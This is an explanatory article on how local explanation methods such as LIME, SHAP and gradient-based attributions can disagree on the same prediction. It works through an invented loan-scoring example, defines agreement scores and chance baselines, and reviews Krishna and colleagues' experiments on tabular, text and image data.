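# Agreement and disagreement between local explanation methods, and what happens when many comparisons are combined

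## What local explanation methods compute

A local explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave one prediction. The methods that produce these explanations are applied after training, and most return a number for each piece of information that went into the prediction, with the largest numbers for the pieces that moved the output most. LIME and SHAP are the two best known. Developers use them to find out whether a model relies on an accidental pattern in its training data, and clinicians use them to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. US law also requires a lender that refuses a consumer loan to tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses proposals to draw those reasons from explanation methods.

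Different local explanation methods sometimes return conflicting lists of important features for the same prediction. Whether that is concerning depends on what each method computes.

### One refusal, two main reasons

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter for an applicant in German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The model estimated the applicant's credit risk at 70%, and the limit for approval was 25%. A language model wrote the letter to convey SHAP's output. The letter gives the length of the requested loan as the strongest reason for the refusal and adds that the applicant's credit history helped slightly.

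That letter is based on one method, and another method might have ranked a different factor first. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), a data scientist describes a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

An invented case, small enough to work by hand, shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender's model computes a risk score from the length of the loan in months and the applicant's existing debt, measured in months of income:

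score = 2 + 1 × (loan length) + 15 × (existing debt)

A trained model is a fixed function of this kind, though real ones are usually far longer and harder to read. Each input quantity is called a feature, and one applicant, with a value for every feature, is called an instance. An attribution is the number a method assigns to one feature for one instance's prediction.

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 60. The applicant wants a 48-month loan and already owes two months' income, which gives a score of 80. SHAP, which compares the applicant with the average applicant, attributes 30 points to loan length and 15 to existing debt. LIME attributes 24 to loan length and 30 to existing debt. So the main reason for the refusal is loan length according to SHAP and existing debt according to LIME, even though the model's formula fits on one line and neither program has made an error.

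### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), based on the idea that a simple linear formula can approximate a complicated model well enough near one instance. LIME varies the input, records the model's output and fits the formula to the results, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

For tables of numbers such as loan files, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the default software does. It cuts the range of each feature into four bins, with about a quarter of the training data in each. Then it makes up a large number of artificial applicants: for every feature it picks a bin at random and draws a value inside that bin. It runs the model on all of them. For each artificial applicant and each feature it notes a 1 if the value lies in the same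 bin as the real applicant's value and a 0 if it does not. Artificial applicants with more 1s count as closer and get more weight. Last, LIME fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the 1s and 0s:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2,\qquad \pi_i=\exp\Big(-\frac{m_i}{2\nu^2}\Big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for artificial applicant $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the 1 or 0 for feature $j$, and $m_i$ counts the features that fall outside the real applicant's bins. The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$.

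It measures how much the model's output rises, on average, when feature $j$ moves from another bin into the applicant's. It has the same unit as the output, which is points of risk score here and probability for many classifiers. Say the artificial loan lengths average 6, 12, 18 and 36 months in the four bins, and the artificial debts average 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 2.5 months of income. The applicant is in the top bin for both. The other three bins average 12 months for loan length and 0.5 months of income for debt. Loan length therefore gets (36 − 12) × 1 = 24 points, and debt gets (2.5 − 0.5) × 15 = 30 points.

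That calculation does not use the applicant's actual figures, 48 months and 2 months' income. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, in general, the default explanation depends only on which bins the instance falls into. It stays the same when a value changes within a bin, but it can change completely when the value crosses a bin boundary. They also show that a coefficient can cancel to zero for some bandwidths.

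LIME perturbs text by deleting words and images by greying out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of features in the fitted formula, so an explanation can omit a feature that narrowly missed being selected.

### SHAP and its reference data

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

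The procedure begins with every feature absent. A model cannot usually run with blanks in its input, so something has to fill them, and that something is the reference data: an input or set of inputs that supplies values for absent features. One by one, SHAP swaps in the applicant's real values and records how far the output moves at each swap. The size of a move can depend on the order of the swaps, so SHAP averages over all orders. Written as a formula:

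$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ runs over every subset of $N$ that leaves out feature $j$. $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the other features take their values from reference data. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

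SHAP attributions, like LIME coefficients, are in units of the model's output. SHAP attributions also sum to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction on the reference data, which LIME coefficients are not guaranteed to do. For a linear model, the SHAP formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the reference average. If the average applicant borrows for 18 months and owes one month's income, loan length gets 1 × (48 − 18) = 30 and debt gets 15 × (2 − 1) = 15. These sum to 45, the difference between the average score of 35 and this applicant's score of 80.

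The order in which SHAP swaps in features matters when the model contains an interaction, a part of the output that depends on features jointly. Suppose the lender adds 12 points for applicants who have both a long loan and a high debt, and SHAP uses a single reference applicant with neither. SHAP credits all 12 points to whichever feature it swaps in second. It averages over the two orders, so each feature gets 6 points.

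With 20 features there are over a million sets, so practical versions take shortcuts. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly. KernelSHAP samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression returns the Shapley values with one particular choice of weights, but not with LIME's weights, which they call heuristic. KernelSHAP also works without bins, so it uses the exact value of 48 months instead of a range.

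They also proved that the Shapley formula is the only additive scheme with three properties they consider desirable, including that the attributions add up to the prediction. This result doesn't settle which explanation is right, though it is sometimes taken to, because it leaves open how to fill in absent features, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Users have a lot of freedom in how they do this, and common choices are an input of all zeros, the average of the data, or a sample of training instances.

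A lender might reasonably prefer to compare refused applicants with people who only just got a loan. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) does this, typically with 50 near-passing applicants for each refused one. It distinguishes between references drawn from the broad near-passing group and references that resemble the applicant. In the invented case, suppose the near-passing applicants average a loan length of 40 months and debt of one month's income, which gives a score of 57. SHAP now attributes 8 points to loan length and 15 to debt, so the main reason has changed from loan length to debt even though the method, model and applicant are the same.

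SHAP can also draw its reference values in two ways. The interventional variant draws them without regard to the applicant's other values, while the observational, or conditional, variant draws only values that plausibly occur alongside them. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares them on a loan-default model trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club. Setting each applicant's top-ranked features to the average lowered the predicted risk of default much more under the interventional ranking. The test favors the interventional variant by design, because it also changes some features and leaves the others alone.

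### The gradient family

Gradient methods look inside the model, or at least at its slope. The plain gradient is

$$g_j=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

that is, how fast the output changes as feature $j$ changes by a tiny amount from its present value. The unit is output per unit of the feature. For our applicant the gradient is 1 point per month of loan and 15 points per month's income of debt, so debt comes first by a wide margin. But measure the loan in years and the debt in weeks of income, and the same model has gradients of 12 and about 3.5. Developers usually rescale features to a common spread before training, which tames the problem and makes the attribution depend on how spread out the training data were. The method also needs a model with a usable slope. The output of a decision-tree model moves in steps, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

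Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, $x_j \cdot g_j$, so the result is in units of output. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order approximation to how the output would change if the input went to zero. The applicant gets 48 for loan length and 30 for debt. Zero serves as the reference data, although nobody chose it, so an applicant with no debt always gets an attribution of zero for debt, even if being debt-free secured the loan.

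SmoothGrad deals with slopes that jump about. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that in an image classifier the gradient can swing sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person. They add random noise to the input many times over and average the gradients:

$$\hat g_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_j},\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

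The result has the same unit as the plain gradient. The user picks the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies $n$. On the original paper's images, noise of 10–20% of the input range looked best, and using more than 50 copies changed little. Some versions average absolute values, which removes the sign that indicates whether a feature pushed towards refusal or approval.

Averaging over a small neighbourhood does not help where the model is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays level afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input plainly made the difference between 0 and 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$, walks in a straight line to the real input and collects the gradient along the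 way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the walk and 0 for the other half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the correct value. Attributions are in units of the output and add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline. The baseline serves as the reference data, and its choice matters as much as the choice of reference data does for SHAP.

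| Method | Unit | Loan length | Existing debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, four bins | points | 24 | 30 |
| SHAP, reference: all applicants | points | 30 | 15 |
| SHAP, reference: near-passing applicants | points | 8 | 15 |
| Gradient | points per unit of feature | 1 | 15 |
| SmoothGrad | points per unit of feature | 1 | 15 |
| Gradient times input | points | 48 | 30 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline: average applicant | points | 30 | 15 |

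Practitioners seem well aware that the raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 held this view. They compare which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign, and agreement scores build on those comparisons.

### What counts as disagreement between methods

Two explanations of why an applicant was refused can differ because they use different methods, or the same method with different settings. For example, SHAP makes a different comparison when it is given different reference data.

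Explanations can also differ between two runs of the same method. LIME draws its artificial applicants at random, KernelSHAP samples sets of features and SmoothGrad adds random noise, so rerunning them with new random draws changes the numbers, sometimes more than slightly. The plain gradient involves no random draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Krishna and colleagues kept the variation between runs small by increasing the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or by using far more samples than recommended.

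Finally, the model itself may have changed. If the lender retrains and the weights come out as 1.5 and 9 instead of 1 and 15, SHAP with the average applicant as reference will give 45 and 9 instead of 30 and 15, because it is describing a different function. Retraining that changes a network's internal numbers but leaves every output the same has no effect on any of the methods above. Krishna and colleagues trained four kinds of model on each of their tabular datasets but compared explanations only within a model.

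A difference between explanations counts as disagreement between methods only if it comes from changing the method, rather than from changing the model or from noise between reruns. An explanation is correct, or faithful in Shanklin and colleagues' terms, if it accurately describes the model, whether or not it agrees with another explanation. Two explanations can therefore agree while both misdescribe the model, or conflict while each is correct for the comparison it makes.

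Three questions remain: how often methods conflict on the same prediction, which predictions they conflict on, and which uncertainties shrink, grow or stay the same when someone combines many such comparisons, across hundreds of applicants or a dozen pairs of methods.

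## How agreement between two explanations is measured

An agreement score measures how similar two explanations of the same prediction are. Researchers need such a score to count how often two methods conflict. They use more than a dozen of them, and the same two explanations can agree under one score but conflict under another.

### What data scientists compare

Six of the scores are based on interviews that Krishna and colleagues held with 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

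Nearly all of them ruled out comparing raw values because the numbers are different kinds of quantity: LIME returns coefficients, while SHAP divides up a total. The loan applicant from the previous section shows that they have a point even when every number is in the same unit. The obvious way to compare raw values is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions:

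$$D(\phi,\phi')=\sqrt{\sum_j(\phi_j-\phi'_j)^2}$$

SHAP gave loan length 30 points and existing debt 15, gradient times input gave them 48 and 30, and LIME gave them 24 and 30. SHAP and gradient times input therefore both rank loan length as the main reason for the refusal, while LIME ranks existing debt first. Measured by raw values, however, SHAP is closer to LIME (a Euclidean distance of 16 points) than to gradient times input (23 points).

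Euclidean distance makes more sense for comparing two runs of the same method, where both lists of attributions measure the same quantity. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, but they warn that the ranking can change even when the distance is small. If two features have attributions of 0.101 and 0.100, lowering the first and raising the second by 0.001 swaps their ranks.

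The data scientists paid attention to four other things:

- Which features are at the top. 21 of them called this "the most critical piece of information", and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10.
- The direction of each top feature's contribution (19 of them). The bankruptcy that counted both for and against a loan denial is an example.
- The order of the top features (18).
- The relative order of particular features they cared about (16), such as whether salary matters more than credit score.

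### The six scores

Let $T_A$ be the $k$ features with the largest attributions according to method A, ignoring signs. Let $r_A(f)$ be the rank of feature $f$ and $s_A(f)$ its sign, and define the same quantities for method B. Krishna and colleagues turned the first item on the list into feature agreement, the share of top features that the two methods have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k}$$

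Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it also has the same sign, and rank agreement counts it only if it is in the same position:

$$\text{sign agreement}=\frac{|\{f\in T_A\cap T_B:\ s_A(f)=s_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{rank agreement}=\frac{|\{f\in T_A\cap T_B:\ r_A(f)=r_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

Signed rank agreement imposes both conditions at once, so it can never be higher than the other three:

$$\text{signed rank agreement}=\frac{|\{f\in T_A\cap T_B:\ r_A(f)=r_B(f),\ s_A(f)=s_B(f)\}|}{k}$$

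The other two scores come from the remark about salary and credit score. They have no $k$. Instead, the user picks a set of $n$ features of interest, which can be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties it equals

$$\text{rank correlation}=1-\frac{6\sum_f\big(r_A(f)-r_B(f)\big)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features that both methods put in the same order. Neither of these scores depends on signs.

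An invented example shows how far apart the six can be. It borrows five features from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants classed as high or low risk, which Krishna and colleagues also used. Two methods explain one prediction:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | age (+) | prior crimes (+) |
| 2 | prior crimes (+) | age (+) |
| 3 | length of jail stay (−) | length of jail stay (+) |
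| 4 | sex (+) | severity of charge (−) |
| 5 | severity of charge (−) | sex (+) |

With $k=3$, and all five features in the last two scores, the results are:

| Score | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1 | both have the same top three |
| Rank agreement | 1/3 | only jail stay is in the same position |
| Sign agreement | 2/3 | jail stay has opposite signs |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | the one feature in the same position has opposite signs |
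| Rank correlation | 0.8 | four features are one place off: 1 − 24/120 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.8 | 2 of 10 pairs are in opposite order |

The methods agree perfectly if the comparison covers only which features matter most, but not at all if each feature's position in the ranking and direction must also match.

Rank agreement is especially strict because a feature that is one place off gets no credit, just like a feature at the other end of the list. Krishna and colleagues therefore tried a weighted version that gives each shared feature a credit of $1-|r_A(f)-r_B(f)|/k$, which raises the score in the example from 0.33 to 0.78. They also tried restricting rank correlation to features in either method's top $k$. This lowers the correlation in the example from 0.8 to 0.5, because one swap among three features reduces it more than two swaps among five.

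### Overlap and ranking scores from other fields

Top-$k$ Jaccard distance divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, and subtracts the result from 1:

$$D_J=1-\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{|T_A\cup T_B|}$$

Jaccard distance contains the same information as feature agreement on a different scale. If two top-three lists share two features, feature agreement is 0.67 and Jaccard distance is 0.5, because two of the four different features in the lists are shared. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) proposes another variant, agreement@k, which works for any number of methods. For each feature in at least one top-$k$ list, it takes the share of methods that include the feature, and then averages these shares. For two methods this equals $k/|T_A\cup T_B|$, which is 0.5 even when the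 lists have nothing in common. A score of 0.6 is therefore poor for agreement@k but middling for feature agreement.

None of these overlap measures considers the order within the list. Rank-biased overlap does, and it gives more weight to the top. It comes from research on search engines, where, as Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain, analysts use it to compare the documents that different engines return for the same query. The version in Hwang and colleagues' paper is

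$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $A_\ell$ is the share of features that the two top-$\ell$ lists have in common. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls further down. In the example the overlaps at depths one to five are 0, 1, 1, 0.75 and 1. Hwang and colleagues set $p=1-1/d$, which is 0.8 for five features and gives a score of 0.77. With $p=0.5$ the mismatch in first place weighs much more and the score drops to 0.48.

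Kendall's coefficient also compares whole rankings, by counting pairs of features in the same and in opposite order. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an explanation method for dependent features, rescales the coefficient to a distance between 0 and 1 and reports it alongside top-$k$ Jaccard distance. Without ties, this distance is 1 minus pairwise rank agreement, so it is 0.2 in the example.

### How much agreement chance produces

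Two lists of top features can overlap by chance. If methods A and B each picked their top $k$ of $d$ features independently at random, each feature in A's list would have probability $k/d$ of being in B's, so feature agreement would average $k/d$.

Krishna and colleagues used the top 5 of 7 features for their main comparison on COMPAS. Random lists of this length have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. Feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, because each list leaves out only two features and so any two lists share at least three of their five. With the top 5 of the 20 features in German Credit, the average for random lists would be 0.25 and the minimum would be zero.

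The chance level differs between scores as well. The table assumes that both rankings are random and that every sign is a coin toss.

| Score | Chance average, top 3 of 5 | Chance average, top 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 |

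The example's rank agreement of 0.33 is above the average expected by chance, while a feature agreement of 0.71 on COMPAS is exactly at the chance average for that measure, despite being the higher number. Even the example's perfect feature agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two random top-three lists from five features contain the same features one time in ten.

One remedy is to subtract the chance level. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) does this with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters. The raters in that study are different models, each explained with SHAP, but the calculation works for different explanation methods too. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected from chance and negative for anything worse. For two methods and their top $k$ features it simplifies to

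$$\kappa=\frac{\text{feature agreement}-k/d}{1-k/d}$$

On the top 5 of 7, a feature agreement of 0.8 becomes a kappa of only 0.3, and the minimum of 0.6 becomes −0.4.

### Null models with a shared ranking

Two explanations of the same prediction should have more in common than two random lists, so agreement above chance shows little. To set a stricter baseline for how much SHAP explanations vary between runs, Hwang and colleagues used null models, which generate random explanations that share some structure. The baseline is the typical distance between two such explanations.

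For rankings they use the Mallows model. It starts from a central ranking and generates variations on it, with probability

$$P(\pi)\propto q^{m(\pi)}$$

where $m(\pi)$ is the number of feature pairs that ranking $\pi$ puts in a different order from the central one. With $q=0.4$, a ranking with one reversed pair is 0.4 times as likely as the central ranking, and a ranking with two reversed pairs is 0.16 times as likely. The model draws two rankings around the same center and measures how far apart they are. Hwang and colleagues did this 20,000 times for each of three values of $q$ (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5), averaged the distances for each value and used the lowest average as their threshold.

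These settings allow the two rankings to differ considerably. For seven features and $q=0.4$, the formula implies that they have the same feature in first place only 43% of the time, compared with 14% for shuffled lists. Even so, a small change can exceed the threshold. The average top-3 Jaccard distance at $q=0.3$ is about 0.3, but two top-three lists that differ at all are at least 0.5 apart, so a run in which the third and fourth features trade places exceeds the threshold.

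Euclidean distance needs a null model for magnitudes, and here Hwang and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution, which splits a fixed total at random. The total $W$ is 0.4, in units of predicted probability, to match the average in their data. A leading group of $h$ features, a third of all features rounded down, receives a share $\rho$ of the total on average. The concentration $\kappa_D$ sets how closely each random split keeps to the average one. For two independent splits $X$ and $Y$,

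$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-Y\rVert^2=\frac{2W^2}{\kappa_D+1}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{h}-\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{d-h}\right)$$

and the baseline is the square root of this. With seven features, $\rho=0.7$ and $\kappa_D=10$, it is about 0.15. Over the range of settings they tried, it runs from about 0.12 to 0.21. The random splits contain no negative numbers, whereas real SHAP values can change sign, so this yardstick fits less well than the one for rankings.

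When two explanations are further apart than the baseline, Hwang and colleagues call the result descriptive and say that it guarantees neither statistical significance nor practical harm. Their ranges come from trying different settings and are not confidence intervals, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. They also chose the central settings to roughly match the variation in their own SHAP results, so the baseline is not an independent standard. A distance above the baseline doesn't show which of the two explanations, if either, misdescribes the model. An explanation can also be unstable even when the distance stays below the baseline. In their reruns of SHAP, Euclidean distance almost never exceeded its baseline, even where the top three features often changed.

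### From a score to a conflict rate

A conflict rate is the share of instances on which the agreement score of two methods falls below a threshold. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same model output and use the same features. If one method explains the probability of refusal and the other the probability of approval, every sign will be reversed and sign agreement will be zero, however well the methods otherwise match. The features can differ too, because software often splits a category such as loan purpose into many yes/no columns, so Hwang and colleagues report one attribution for the original category. For images, Krishna and colleagues compared LIME only with KernelSHAP, because both score patches of the picture while the gradient methods score single pixels.

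Whether two explanations conflict depends on the score used. With a threshold of 0.75, the COMPAS example counts as a conflict under rank, sign and signed rank agreement, but not under the other three scores.

The choice of $k$ matters as much. In the same example, feature agreement is 0 for $k=1$, then 1, 1, 0.75 and 1 as $k$ goes from 2 to 5. It is always 1 when $k$ equals the number of features, because every method's list then contains all of them. Rank agreement does not have to reach 1, and Krishna and colleagues found that it fell as $k$ grew. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) describes the trade-off for text, where a $k$ that is too low leaves out important words and one that is too high adds unimportant ones and inflates agreement.

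Kamp and colleagues tried to avoid a fixed $k$. They applied six methods to a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a word as important if its attribution was above the input's average and higher than that of both its neighbors. This selected an average of 4.5 words per input for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. Compared with using a fixed $k$, agreement improved mainly for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and only when the fixed $k$ was 5 or less. Letting $k$ vary also means that two methods can select different numbers of words, which limits their agreement score. If one selects four words and the other seven, agreement@k cannot exceed 0.79, even if all four are among the seven.

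A threshold can be less precise than it looks because feature agreement may take only a few values. With the top 5 of 7 features, agreement can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A threshold of 0.6 or lower therefore gives a conflict rate of zero for any two methods on any data. All thresholds above 0.6 and up to 0.8 give the same conflict rate, which is 48% for random lists. Above 0.8, the rate for random lists rises to 95%.

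Finally, a conflict rate needs a rule for ties, which are common in explanations. LIME can cap the number of features it reports and leave the rest at zero, and gradient times input gives zero to any feature whose value is zero. Suppose LIME reports three of the seven COMPAS features, and all three are in the other method's top five. The software must then complete LIME's top five with two of the four features tied at zero. Feature agreement is 1 if it happens to pick the same two as the other method, and 0.6 if it picks the other two.

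Pairwise rank agreement depends on the order of the dataset's columns when one method ties two features and the other doesn't. For each pair of features, Krishna and colleagues' formula checks whether the first is more important than the second under each method, and counts an agreement if the results match. Suppose method A ties age and sex, and method B ranks age higher. If age comes first, the pair counts as a disagreement, because age is more important than sex under B but not under A. If sex comes first, the same pair counts as an agreement, because sex is not more important than age under either method.

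Researchers handle ties in different ways. *MCIR* uses a tie-corrected version of Kendall's coefficient. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which reuses the six scores, treats zero as a third sign, so a feature with a zero attribution in one explanation and a positive one in the other counts as a sign disagreement. Hwang and colleagues let their software's default sorting routine break exact ties. Corsi and Urbano found that rank-biased overlap scores that properly account for ties can differ substantially from scores computed by breaking ties at random or by an arbitrary label.

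## How often methods conflict on the same prediction

How often explanation methods conflict varies with the methods and the data. On photographs, one pair of methods agrees almost perfectly, while another does not agree at all. On news items, most pairs rank the important words differently. Many published comparisons do not measure conflict on the same prediction, because they compare each method's overall ranking of features across many predictions.

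Krishna and colleagues ran the experiment that shaped later work. Their paper first circulated in 2022, and the final numbers are in the 2024 journal version.

### Krishna and colleagues' experiment

They used six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Six methods make 15 pairs.

For tabular data, they used COMPAS, which has seven features per defendant, and German Credit, which has 20 per loan applicant. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model, and explained the predictions for 1,198 defendants and 200 applicants. For text, they trained an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads words in sequence, to sort AG News items into four topics, and explained 7,600 of its predictions. For images, they explained the predictions of ResNet-18, an existing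 network that recognizes 1,000 kinds of object, on 1,449 photographs.

Some pairs of methods could not be compared in every setting. Tree models have no usable gradient, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could explain them. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored segments of the picture while the four gradient methods scored single pixels, so only the seven pairs within those two groups could be compared. Altogether, the design yields about 169,000 instance-level comparisons, two thirds of them on news items.

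Krishna and colleagues call disagreement non-trivial when an agreement score is below 0.75 or a rank correlation is below 0.5. They applied these thresholds to averages over all instances, so their main results are average scores rather than conflict rates, with box plots showing the spread.

### Defendants and loan applicants

On COMPAS, agreement between methods depended mostly on how closely related they were. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, whatever the model, the score or the number of top features. Pairs that mixed the two groups, such as the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients, consistently disagreed more. This fits the loan example, where the plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave identical attributions.

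People saw the same pattern when Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of COMPAS explanations. Everyone who saw the plain gradient next to SmoothGrad thought they agreed at least to some extent, and everyone who saw the plain gradient next to Integrated Gradients thought they disagreed at least to some extent. Over all pairs, 68% of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree". That percentage doesn't measure how common conflicts are, because Krishna and colleagues had picked cases with high disagreement. When asked about their own work, 14 of the 19 participants who used explanation methods and answered said they had seen such disagreements, and three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention to the issue.

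On the COMPAS neural network, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were slightly higher than the other scores. At least part of that gap comes from chance, since random lists average 0.71 on feature agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement.

Rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS for both the logistic regression and the neural network. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because German Credit has more features, which leaves more room for different rankings. But the two datasets are hard to compare directly, because the rank agreement expected by chance is one divided by the number of features. It drops from 0.14 on COMPAS to 0.05 on German Credit even if the methods don't change.

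Krishna and colleagues also compared methods on two added datasets, the larger with 128 features, using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. Overall agreement did not change drastically, but LIME and KernelSHAP had a much lower rank correlation with the other methods on the 128-feature dataset. More features therefore don't seem to cause more conflict in general, although they may for methods that have to sample combinations of features.

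Krishna and colleagues also suggest that disagreement grows with model complexity. On both datasets, disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for the logistic regression. This is weak evidence, since it compares only two models on two small tabular datasets. The random forest and the boosted trees had similar levels of disagreement, but with only one pair of methods to compare. The neural network's extra complexity also did not make it more accurate than the logistic regression (73% against 75% on COMPAS, and 64% against 65% on German Credit).

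Agreement between methods varies widely around the average from one person to another. On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to put the features in opposite order. For most models and pairs on both datasets, the correlation was near zero or negative for several people. The size of the spread can be estimated roughly from the standard errors. The highest on the COMPAS neural network was 0.01 over 1,198 defendants, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.35 between defendants, a large spread for a score that runs from 0 to 1. Two methods that average 0.6 could score 0.25 for one defendant and 0.95 for another, and neither score would be unusual.

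### News items and photographs

Disagreement was stronger on text than on tables. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of the average item. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1, meaning that fewer than one in ten of those words was in the same position in both explanations. Random rankings of 44 words, roughly the average length, would score about 0.02, so the methods did better than chance.

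The gradient methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP. Gradient times input and the plain gradient had an average feature agreement of 0.61, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. On COMPAS, however, they were among the pairs that consistently disagreed.

LIME's rank correlation with the other five methods averaged 0.27, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.113. If KernelSHAP's correlations with the four gradient methods averaged zero or more, its correlation with LIME was at most five times 0.113, or 0.57.

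On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely under every score:

| Score | LIME and KernelSHAP, image segments |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

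Krishna and colleagues conclude that disagreement may depend on how finely the features divide the picture. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the methods along with the feature size, because no pair of methods scored both segments and pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP are also similar, since both fit a weighted linear formula. Short rankings are also more likely to match by chance. Two random rankings of three segments are identical one time in six, while two random rankings of tens of thousands of pixels almost never are. Adding up the pixel attributions within each segment and comparing the gradient methods again would show how much of the difference comes from feature size.

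Disagreement was slightly lower with variants of the scores that give credit for near misses. Krishna and colleagues also tried a seventh method, L2X, which trains a separate model to pick out the important features. It agreed poorly with the other six on COMPAS.

### Other comparisons on the same input

Other researchers were studying the same problem in language and software at about the time the paper first circulated. *Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024) summarizes two of these studies from 2022.

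In a language model, attention weights determine how much each word draws on the others. Some researchers had treated these weights as explanations and checked them against methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients. Neely and colleagues found that attention correlated poorly with SHAP and with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input. They argued that rank correlation should not be the only test of an explanation, since agreement with another method may not be enough to show that an explanation is valid.

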